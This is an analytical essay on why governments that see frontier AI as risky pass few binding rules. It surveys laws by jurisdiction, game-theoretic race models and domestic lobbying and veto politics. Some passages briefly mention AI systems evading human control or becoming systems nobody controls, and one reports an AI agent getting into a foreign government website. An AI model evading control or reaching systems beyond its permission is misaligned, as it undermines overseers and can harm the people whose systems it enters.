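# Why governments that recognise the risks of frontier AI regulate it so little: coordination failures between countries and between ministries

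## What frontier AI rules exist, and what counts as a coordination failure

Researchers and officials use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Since 2023, ministers, heads of government and the Secretary-General of the United Nations have warned publicly that these systems could do severe harm, and several governments have set up institutes to test them. Far fewer have passed laws that impose duties on developers. New York Times reporters Satariano and Kang found in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (September 2026) that governments around the world were struggling to keep pace with the technology.

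Some explanations for why governments regulate frontier AI so little point to coordination failures. In these accounts, each government, ministry or legislator might accept strict rules if the others did, but none will go first. Judging whether this is right requires knowing what rules already exist and how to distinguish a failure to coordinate from a lack of interest.

### What frontier AI is, and why its harm crosses borders

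Much of the policy debate starts from the definition of frontier AI that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They apply the term to highly capable foundation models (models that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because many precautions have to come before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For instance, they think more targeted law should cover a program that searches only for toxic molecules.

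Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute, and lawmakers have since turned to numerical thresholds. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A Chinese draft of October 2026 uses the same computing threshold, but a model can also qualify through a size of two trillion parameters or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Ordinary models will cross a fixed computing threshold as hardware gets cheaper, and a clever training method can produce a leading model below it, whereas a top-ten ranking keeps pace with the field.

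Harm from these models crosses borders because people anywhere can use them over the internet. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can reliably recall the copies. Accidents can also cross borders, as when an agent belonging to OpenAI, a Californian company, got into an Australian health department website in June 2026. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls AI a transnational threat and argues that international law already obliges states to act on it.

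A government can still make access to its market conditional on following its rules. Australia's planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there, wherever it is based. But this does little about foreign models that are still in testing or that anyone can download. So a country that regulates well is still exposed to risks from developers elsewhere, while countries that did nothing get some of the safety benefits of its rules.

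### The kinds of rule

A rule is binding when it puts a legal duty on developers and an authority can enforce it. Pledges, guidance and statements of principle are voluntary, however strict their wording.

Transparency duties are the mildest binding rules and the core of the American state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. New York will also require a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it is released. Companies write the frameworks themselves, but New York's law lists the subjects they must cover, such as risk assessment, the security of model weights and incident response.

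Incident reporting goes further, because it gives officials facts that a company might prefer to keep private. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in some New York cases. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and much less for the largest developers, so most of the deterrence probably has to come from the risk to a company's reputation.

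Testing before release and outside audits address a different weakness, which is that developers otherwise assess themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for systemic risks. An Illinois law requires annual independent audits of compliance starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Britain's AI Security Institute has a strong reputation for testing, but no statute gives it access to models. Its work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

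The strictest option is licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in 2023, but neither the EU nor any American state has adopted it. China comes closest. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* mentions an existing licensing regime alongside strict controls on content. The October draft would also require licences to export the most advanced models.

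A law can let officials stop a particular model without requiring developers to hold licences. EU authorities can ultimately block a model across the Union. A draft federal bill that the developer Anthropic has circulated in Congress would make blocking one much harder in the United States. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that there is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

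Voluntary commitments are more common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, as LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The main text in Washington, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. Twenty Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline pact on AI agents on 4 November. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) lists risk assessment, monitoring and emergency cut-offs among its measures. On paper, signatories commit to more than California's law requires of a company, but nobody can take them to court for ignoring the pact. Documents issued by governments can also be non-binding. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the government issued in September 2026, "outlines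 principles", according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### Who had binding duties in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Binding duties on frontier developers? | Main rule or proposal, with date |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | AI Act duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; power to fine them since 2 August 2026 |
| United States, federal | No | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 23 July 2026, had not become law |
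| United States, states | Yes, in some | California since January 2026; New York from 1 January 2027; Illinois from the start of 2027 |
| China | Yes, mainly on content and exports | Existing content and licensing rules; registration of exports of listed AI technologies since 16 October 2026 |
| Britain | No | A committee of MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill on 18 November 2026 |
| South Korea | Yes | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models and a grace period before fines |
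| Japan | No enforceable duty | AI Promotion Act of May 2025, which has no penalties |
| India | No | Voluntary governance guidelines of November 2025 |
| Canada | No | The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | Not yet | Plan for binding standards and a regulator, announced on 10 November 2026 |

A "yes" in the table can refer to quite limited rules. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the basic European duties on model providers as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Only providers of the most powerful models have further safety duties. The often-quoted fine of 7 percent of worldwide turnover applies to a separate list of banned practices, such as social scoring. In China, the one new duty that took effect in October falls on exporters, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's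 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets it as a way for Beijing to gather data before deciding what to license.

The American federal government has no binding rules for frontier AI developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so that state's law reaches much of the world's frontier development. Congress may change that. The FRONTIER Act's original text would have barred states from imposing new duties of their own on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Australia's position was also unsettled. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called his country "the first mover", but the duties depend on legislation that iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* still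 described as forthcoming.

### Concern without law

Britain shows most clearly how far a government's statements about AI risk can go beyond its laws. In September 2023 its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke of "a dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's official account of his remarks, shows him asking the companies to be transparent and offering them the services of the AI Security Institute, but not obliging them to do anything. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to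 see a model, demand an incident report or halt a release.

Governments that have commissioned a shared review of the evidence on AI risks cannot easily claim to be unaware of them. Some thirty countries back the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had its second edition in 2026. The report assesses what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI and leaves the choice of policy to governments.

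The New York Times survey is broader. Its longer version, in The Indian Express, draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, who described one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policy on it. The reporters found bills that stalled without a vote and many countries that were waiting for a signal from Washington or Beijing. They listed India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya among the countries taking a light-touch or wait-and-see approach, though Australia announced its plan about six weeks later. They attributed the gap to national politics, limited technical know-how, geopolitical divisions and the fear of falling behind. The interviews can establish that officials and experts talk about these motives, but not how much each one matters. The survey calls the result "a policy vacuum", which is too strong because California and the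 EU both had enforceable rules that year.

Druzin and colleagues complain more narrowly that existing laws deal with privacy, fraud or consumer safety and leave out the gravest risk, human extinction. That was fair when they wrote, but it is less accurate now that New York's law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks. Still, the states mostly require disclosure and don't limit how much risk a company may take.

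### What a coordination failure is

A coordination failure is an outcome that all the parties like less than another they could reach together, but that none of them can improve for itself by acting alone. Suppose two governments must each choose whether to regulate their AI developers or wait. Each values rules in both countries at 3, being the only one to wait at 2, rules in neither country at 1, and being the only one to regulate at 0. If neither has rules, a government that regulates alone drops from 1 to 0, so both wait, although both would prefer the outcome worth 3.

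If the value of waiting alone rises from 2 to 4, the governments get stuck at the same outcome, but each would also be tempted to abandon a common rule even after agreeing to it. Game theorists call this second case a prisoner's dilemma, and many economists reserve "coordination failure" for the first. The definition above covers both.

The evidence needs to establish whether this government would regulate if it could count on the others to do so. At least three other situations also result in no legislation but call for a different answer.

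Some governments may not believe in the risk, and these would decline to regulate even if every rival did. Their doubt is reasonable, since scientists have reached no consensus on whether AI threatens human existence, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. But it is hard to attribute this doubt to a prime minister who talks of tipping points, unless he is being insincere.

Others accept that there is some risk but still prefer few rules, because they expect the rules to do more harm than good. President Donald Trump has argued that regulation would hurt innovation and cede ground to China. If China accepted the same limits, the second objection would lose most of its force, but the first would remain. At the United Nations in September 2026, he also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which suggests that he is not just waiting for other countries to join in. A preference for few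 rules therefore seems to explain much of the White House's position.

A government may also want a rule but not know what to write. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to revise it to cover general-purpose models. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, has said that those who adopted it could not conceive of what AI can now do. This explanation is weaker for 2026, when a ministry that wanted a modest law had models to copy. New York's law, the FRONTIER Act and the Chinese draft all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and California, New York and Illinois passed broadly similar requirements. An ambitious law, with pass marks for dangerous capabilities, is much harder to write.

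The clearest sign of a real coordination problem in the survey comes from Brussels. According to an unnamed source, a meeting on 4 September 2026 left Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and her colleagues asking whether tighter rules would harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not tighten theirs. That is almost exactly the conditional reasoning that marks a coordination failure. But the EU had already legislated once without waiting for other countries, so the fear of going first evidently does not stop every law.

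The same test applies inside a country. Coordination fails when legislators or departments would all prefer some law to none but cannot agree on one. If a senator blocks a bill because he dislikes it, that is not a coordination failure, since he got what he wanted.

The problem therefore has three parts. Between countries, each government fears losing companies, investment or strategic advantage to its rivals if it imposes binding rules on developers first. Within a country, a government that wants a rule must win over legislators, parties and industries, any of which can delay it or trade it away. Between ministries, each department checks a proposal for harm to its own remit, so the text that reaches the cabinet is often the one that no department objected to strongly enough to block.

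## Why each country waits for the others

A government that puts strict rules on its frontier developers bears most of the burden itself, while people everywhere share the reduction in risk. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, warned that countries might delay or forgo regulation to stay competitive. Whether trust between governments would be enough to prevent this depends largely on how much a country gains by regulating less strictly than others.

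### Two countries, two choices

Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or light rules for their developers. Each country that chooses strict rules lowers a risk that both face, a benefit worth 2 to each. The country with strict rules also loses 3 if the other has light rules, because its companies compete with rivals under light rules, but only 1 if both have strict rules. If only one country has light rules, it gains another 2 from business that moves there.

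If both countries are strict, each gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If both are light, each gets 0. If only A is strict, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 and B gets 2 + 2 = 4. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **A light** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off with light rules: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B is strict, and 0 instead of −1 if B is light. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 0 when each could have had 3 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A would prefer light rules even if it were certain that B would be strict.

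If the diverted business is worth 0 and everything else stays the same, a country with light rules gets only 2 when the other is strict. A country that expects the other to be strict therefore prefers strict rules too, which give it 3. A country that expects the other to be light still chooses light rules, because it gets 0 instead of −1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Two outcomes are now stable, both countries strict or both light, and A should choose strict rules if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

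Reducing the value of the diverted business to anything below 1 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but if some of that business remains, A has to be surer that B will be strict. If the diverted business is worth 0.5, for instance, A needs to put the chance that B will be strict above two-thirds.

The coordination problem would disappear if no business moved and the burden of strict rules were 1 even for a country that acted alone. That country would get 1 next to a neighbour with light rules, against 0 if it kept its own rules light. Any government that believed in the risk would then regulate without waiting. So anyone who blames missing rules on other countries has to show that acting alone is a heavy burden.

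The two games call for different policies. In a stag hunt, governments mainly need assurance. They could announce their rules together, or pass laws that take effect when the other country's law does, and afterwards neither would have a reason to back out. In a prisoner's dilemma, an announcement changes nothing by itself. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by closing a market to companies from countries with light regulation or by penalising a country later for breaking its word.

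Repeating the game can create that penalty. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each will regulate lightly from then on once it sees the other do so. Staying strict is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight a government puts on next year relative to this one, and cheating is worth 4 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds if δ is at least 0.25, a low threshold. But if cheating stays hidden for four years, δ must be at least about 0.71. The threat also fails in a contest that ends with the first winner, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone.

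*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives compatible advice, based on role-playing exercises. The best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then making agreements with rigorous verification. Players in a simulation have little to lose, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

### How business moves, and how governments respond

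Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules to attract or keep companies that could go elsewhere. Companies engage in regulatory arbitrage when they exploit the differences between those rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the process as a three-step game in *AI regulation* (2025).

In this model, a government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers at home. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to activity in other countries. The model's example of successful evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and Europeans could use the service although the scanning might have infringed copyright in Europe. The example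 for the third step is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after a court had ruled that Microsoft need not hand over emails stored in European data centres.

Within one country, the game can end in compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies' withdrawal. A government may also decide not to regulate at all if it expects to spend more on chasing evaders than the rule is worth, so the prospect of arbitrage can prevent a law even if no company moves.

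Competition between countries gives companies more leverage, because a company that saves money by moving can share the savings with the country that receives it. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave the state reason to keep taxes and regulation light while other EU members bore some of the consequences. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded Biden-era safety measures, as a similar invitation to AI companies.

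They expect one of four global outcomes:

- Local regimes coexist, and governments tolerate some arbitrage.
- Governments harmonise their rules.
- One jurisdiction's rules spread to the others.
- Markets fragment, and companies must build separate products or abandon some countries.

The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose when they cannot sell the same product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues predict that AI regulation will be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation, mostly within blocs of friendly countries, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security.

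The framework has no measured quantities and could fit almost any result after the fact, so the prediction rests mostly on a reading of geopolitics. The record so far is mixed. American and Chinese texts use the same computing threshold, which gives the two countries a shared definition but not shared duties.

The framework is more useful for working out which rules a company can escape. The EU's AI Act already takes the third step, since it covers providers anywhere if their systems affect the EU market. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to comply if it wants European customers. It is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done abroad, which gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. Otherwise, a company's main threats are to invest in another country or to keep its product out of Europe.

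### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Most of the research on this question concerns pollution. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. He also cites a meta-analysis by Cohen and Tubb as confirmation that such rules drive innovation.

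These findings should make governments less fearful, but they apply imperfectly to AI. A steelworks is hard to move, whereas a company can serve a model over the internet from almost anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues argue that evasion is much cheaper for such intangible products, though data centres are fixed assets too. The studies may also understate how much relocation stricter rules would have caused, because governments that feared relocation probably softened their environmental rules before passing them.

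AI companies have talked about leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if the rules there were too onerous, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. The AI Act became law the following year and OpenAI did not leave. Anthropic warned the White House in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but the warning was about energy supply. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43 percent of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain had no binding rules for frontier developers, so such rules can hardly have been the reason, and the same submission described capital leaving for the United States.

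Companies have carried out the milder threat of withholding products. Apple and Meta both chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues quote a complaint about the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The companies made these decisions before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they were reacting to other European laws or to rules they expected. Europeans lost access to some products, but that is different from losing an industry. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that Europe's technology gap is due more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than to digital regulation.

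California offers a more direct test of whether regulation drives companies away. In 2024 its governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill after technology companies cited the innovation race, according to Lancieri and colleagues. The milder transparency law that followed has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed. This shows that a light rule doesn't make AI companies leave a technology cluster within a year, but it is little evidence about stricter rules such as licensing.

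Disclosure duties, then, probably divert so little business that the game becomes a stag hunt or the problem disappears. Nobody knows how much business would be diverted by a rule that could delay a release by months. Even so, governments have often acted on the fear of losing business. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, and that no major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI, partly from concern that the work would move elsewhere.

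The same essay calls waiting rational for small jurisdictions, which have to take rules from others. Their waiting is only partly a coordination failure. In the payoff example, each country's strictness cuts the shared risk by 2, but a country with no frontier developer and a small market may cut it by almost nothing, so it would gain little from its own law even if every other country had one. According to the essay, those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and those with the least leverage have the most interest. If so, promises of reciprocity will matter mainly among the few governments whose rules developers cannot ignore.

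### How one market's rules can spread

The mechanism Bradford named the "Brussels effect" works in the opposite direction from arbitrage. It occurs when a large market adopts a strict rule and companies decide that making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate version for each market. They then follow the rule even where no law requires it. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which put USB-C connectors on new iPhones everywhere, although the EU required them only within its own territory.

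The effect occurs only if the market is too valuable to abandon, its regulator can enforce the rules, and the product is expensive to make in separate versions. Other governments must also be willing to let the stricter product in, as they were when Apple changed its connector, because no country cared much about keeping the old one.

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition on divisibility. Training a leading model is very expensive, so a developer has good reason to train one model for all its customers. If European law requires the developer to test that model for dangerous capabilities, the results also apply to the copy that serves users in Brazil. People in any country can also read the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's law. But a company can easily switch off a feature or filter a model's answers differently in one region. Rules about training, testing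 and disclosure should therefore spread more readily than rules about how people may use a finished product.

Where the Brussels effect works, countries gain less by keeping their rules light. A company that follows the strict EU rule everywhere saves nothing by moving, so the business diverted to countries with lighter rules falls towards zero. The prisoner's dilemma can then become a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to regulate if the others do. The effect may also weaken the case for legislating outside the EU, because other countries get some of the protection without passing their own laws. They then depend on the EU to keep enforcing its rules.

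Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will have this effect on a large scale, because too much is at stake for other countries to let a foreign jurisdiction set the terms. Abiri notes that Washington has also pressed its allies to regulate lightly. And as the withheld releases suggest, a developer, unlike a phone maker, can keep a single model for the rest of the world and not offer it in Europe, and will do so whenever compliance costs more than European sales are worth.

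### Racing for a lead

Besides companies and jobs, a government may hope that light rules will help its developers reach a decisive capability first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race, in which teams try to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

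In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), as long as this is below 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more rivals or more enmity, and more precautions when skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

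The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend entirely on the chosen inputs and are not forecasts, but they show the model's surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge has no such reason to cut them. However, when enmity and μ are both low, open information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding rivals can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

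Governments still have reason not to keep their AI programmes secret from each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can advance in secret until it deploys a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. Knowing exactly how close a rival is may therefore encourage corner-cutting, but promises are easier to sustain when each side can see whether the other has broken them. An agreement on frontier AI needs information about violations, which inspectors would probably find hard to collect without also revealing something about how close each country is.

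Fudenberg and Koh also show that a race is not inevitable. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. If the danger is high enough, pacing is the only equilibrium, because the leader does not want to destroy its own future profits. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That would require both governments to recognise the danger, because a government that thinks the danger is small will race however large it really is.

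*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar case about states racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that the danger makes such a race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), specifies when this holds. In their model, two states either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause.

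A simplified version with two equal states shows where the switch happens. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, and assume that a racing state always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2.3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that figure and a stag hunt above it. If the loser still gets 0.3 because some benefits spill over, the switch comes at about 1.3. A government can therefore make restraint easier by making defeat less frightening for its rival, even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

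The full model of Roussel and colleagues also allows for unequal states. The temptation to sprint is strongest when the two are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because concern about losing control of AI is growing, but they cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what governments believe. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

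### The argument for winning first and regulating later

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three premises: that a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the country that wins is more secure despite the risks it took.

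Abiri cites how quickly China caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on competing answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing, published models, and researchers who change employers and countries. Developers released 65.7 percent of new foundation models openly in 2023.

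These figures are too old to show how far Chinese or open models trailed in late 2026. They may also have understated the gap at the time. A test on which all the leading models score near the maximum cannot show a large difference between them, and public comparisons leave out models that companies so far use only internally. Abiri's general point about diffusion is sound, but a gap that closed quickly in one year can widen again later.

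If rivals can copy a capability within months, a country gains little by racing to develop it. It also gains little by making only its own developers handle it safely, because the same dangerous capability soon arrives from somewhere with fewer rules. Fast diffusion is therefore a better argument for common rules than for regulating alone.

Abiri disputes the second premise, arguing that well-designed rules need not slow companies much. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent for firms in its "sandbox", a supervised testing scheme. The median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced fees and fixed timetables. Both examples show that a regulator with money and clear procedures works faster than one without them, but neither compares having a regulator with having none. A survey that he presents as early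 evidence on AI regulation is about investors in digital assets. He concedes that bad rules hold companies back, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

His evidence from China is more relevant. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, although American opponents of regulation often suggest that Chinese companies face no such constraints. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months during a security assessment, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The Chinese government also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 draft, so it seems to weigh safety and control against speed too.

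On the third premise, Abiri argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks, then to AI-assisted biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. The biological case is the strongest, because a capability that spreads would help attackers everywhere, including those who target the country that developed it. His discussion of disinformation is mostly about social media platforms, so it has less bearing on frontier developers. He is also careless in places. He says that the weights of Meta's Llama-3 leaked within days, but the news report he cites is from March 2023 and is about the original LLaMA.

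Abiri acknowledges that the sacrifice might be rational if a one-year lead brought decisive benefits, and the best reply to him is that it might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, has argued that early leads in advanced AI could compound through recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A rival six months behind might then be several generations behind in capability, and the gap would grow. Gaps between rivals have narrowed in the past, but this is poor evidence against Bostrom's argument because people still did most of the research then.

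A lead might also make the leader safer. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is known, the top team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a team that is far ahead can be more careful. On this view, a country that regulates too early uses up the lead it will need to be careful at the most dangerous stage.

This reply has merit, but it supports less deregulation than its advocates usually want. A lead makes a project safer only if the developer uses it to take precautions, and a company with domestic competitors close behind may be unwilling to. OpenAI's nearest rival may well be Anthropic or Google. A national rule can slow all three equally, which removes that pressure without changing their order. It also reduces the country's lead over foreign developers, so the length of the delay matters. Publishing a safety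 framework probably takes days or weeks of staff time and hardly delays a release, while a six-month hold like the one on ERNIE Bot could use up most of a lead that is only months long.

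## Why concern does not become law at home: the United States Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not, although the states and Congress face the same Chinese competitors. Fear of foreign rivals therefore can't fully explain the lack of a federal law. Much of the remaining explanation is how Congress makes law, particularly whom a rule burdens and how many people can block it.

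### Who pays and who organises

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. For example, a law might cost five AI developers $40 million each and spare each of 340 million Americans an expected loss of $3. The law would be worth having, since it would save about $1 billion at a cost of $200 million. But each developer would gain by spending anything up to $40 million to defeat it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $3, especially if other people might campaign for it instead.

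Frontier AI rules fit this pattern closely. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who cosponsored the main federal bill, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" at the top of the field (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The timing of costs and benefits also discourages legislation. Leicht (2024) pointed out in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that rules on future technology impose their costs at once and deliver their benefits later. Companies complain about the paperwork in the first year, but if the law prevents an attack in the fifth, nobody finds out and no politician gets the credit. Some members of Congress wanted to leave the subject until after the November 2026 elections, according to The Indian Express.

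Olson's argument is less useful for predicting what companies will ask for. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The industry has put much of its effort into getting one national rule that overrides state laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

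The Indian Express also mentions "intense corporate lobbying" over the federal bill. Official disclosures don't show how much difference the lobbying made, because companies report what they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take.

### How each veto narrows what can pass

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis showed in *Veto Players* (2002) why adding more of them makes change harder. Each prefers some possible laws to the status quo, and a law can pass only if all of them prefer it.

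If we rate the strictness of federal duties from 0, their current level, to 10, a politician whose ideal is 3 will accept anything below 6, because that is closer to 3 than 0 is. In a hypothetical case, the House majority's ideal is 6, the decisive senator's is 3 and the president's is 1. The House would accept anything on the scale, the senator anything below 6 and the president only something below 2. The law therefore has to be below 2, although most of Congress wants much stricter duties.

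Adding a veto player with an ideal of 4 would make no difference, because the president already rules out everything that player would reject. Adding one with an ideal of 0 would rule out every law. An extra veto player can never widen the range of laws that can pass, but the players' positions matter more than their number.

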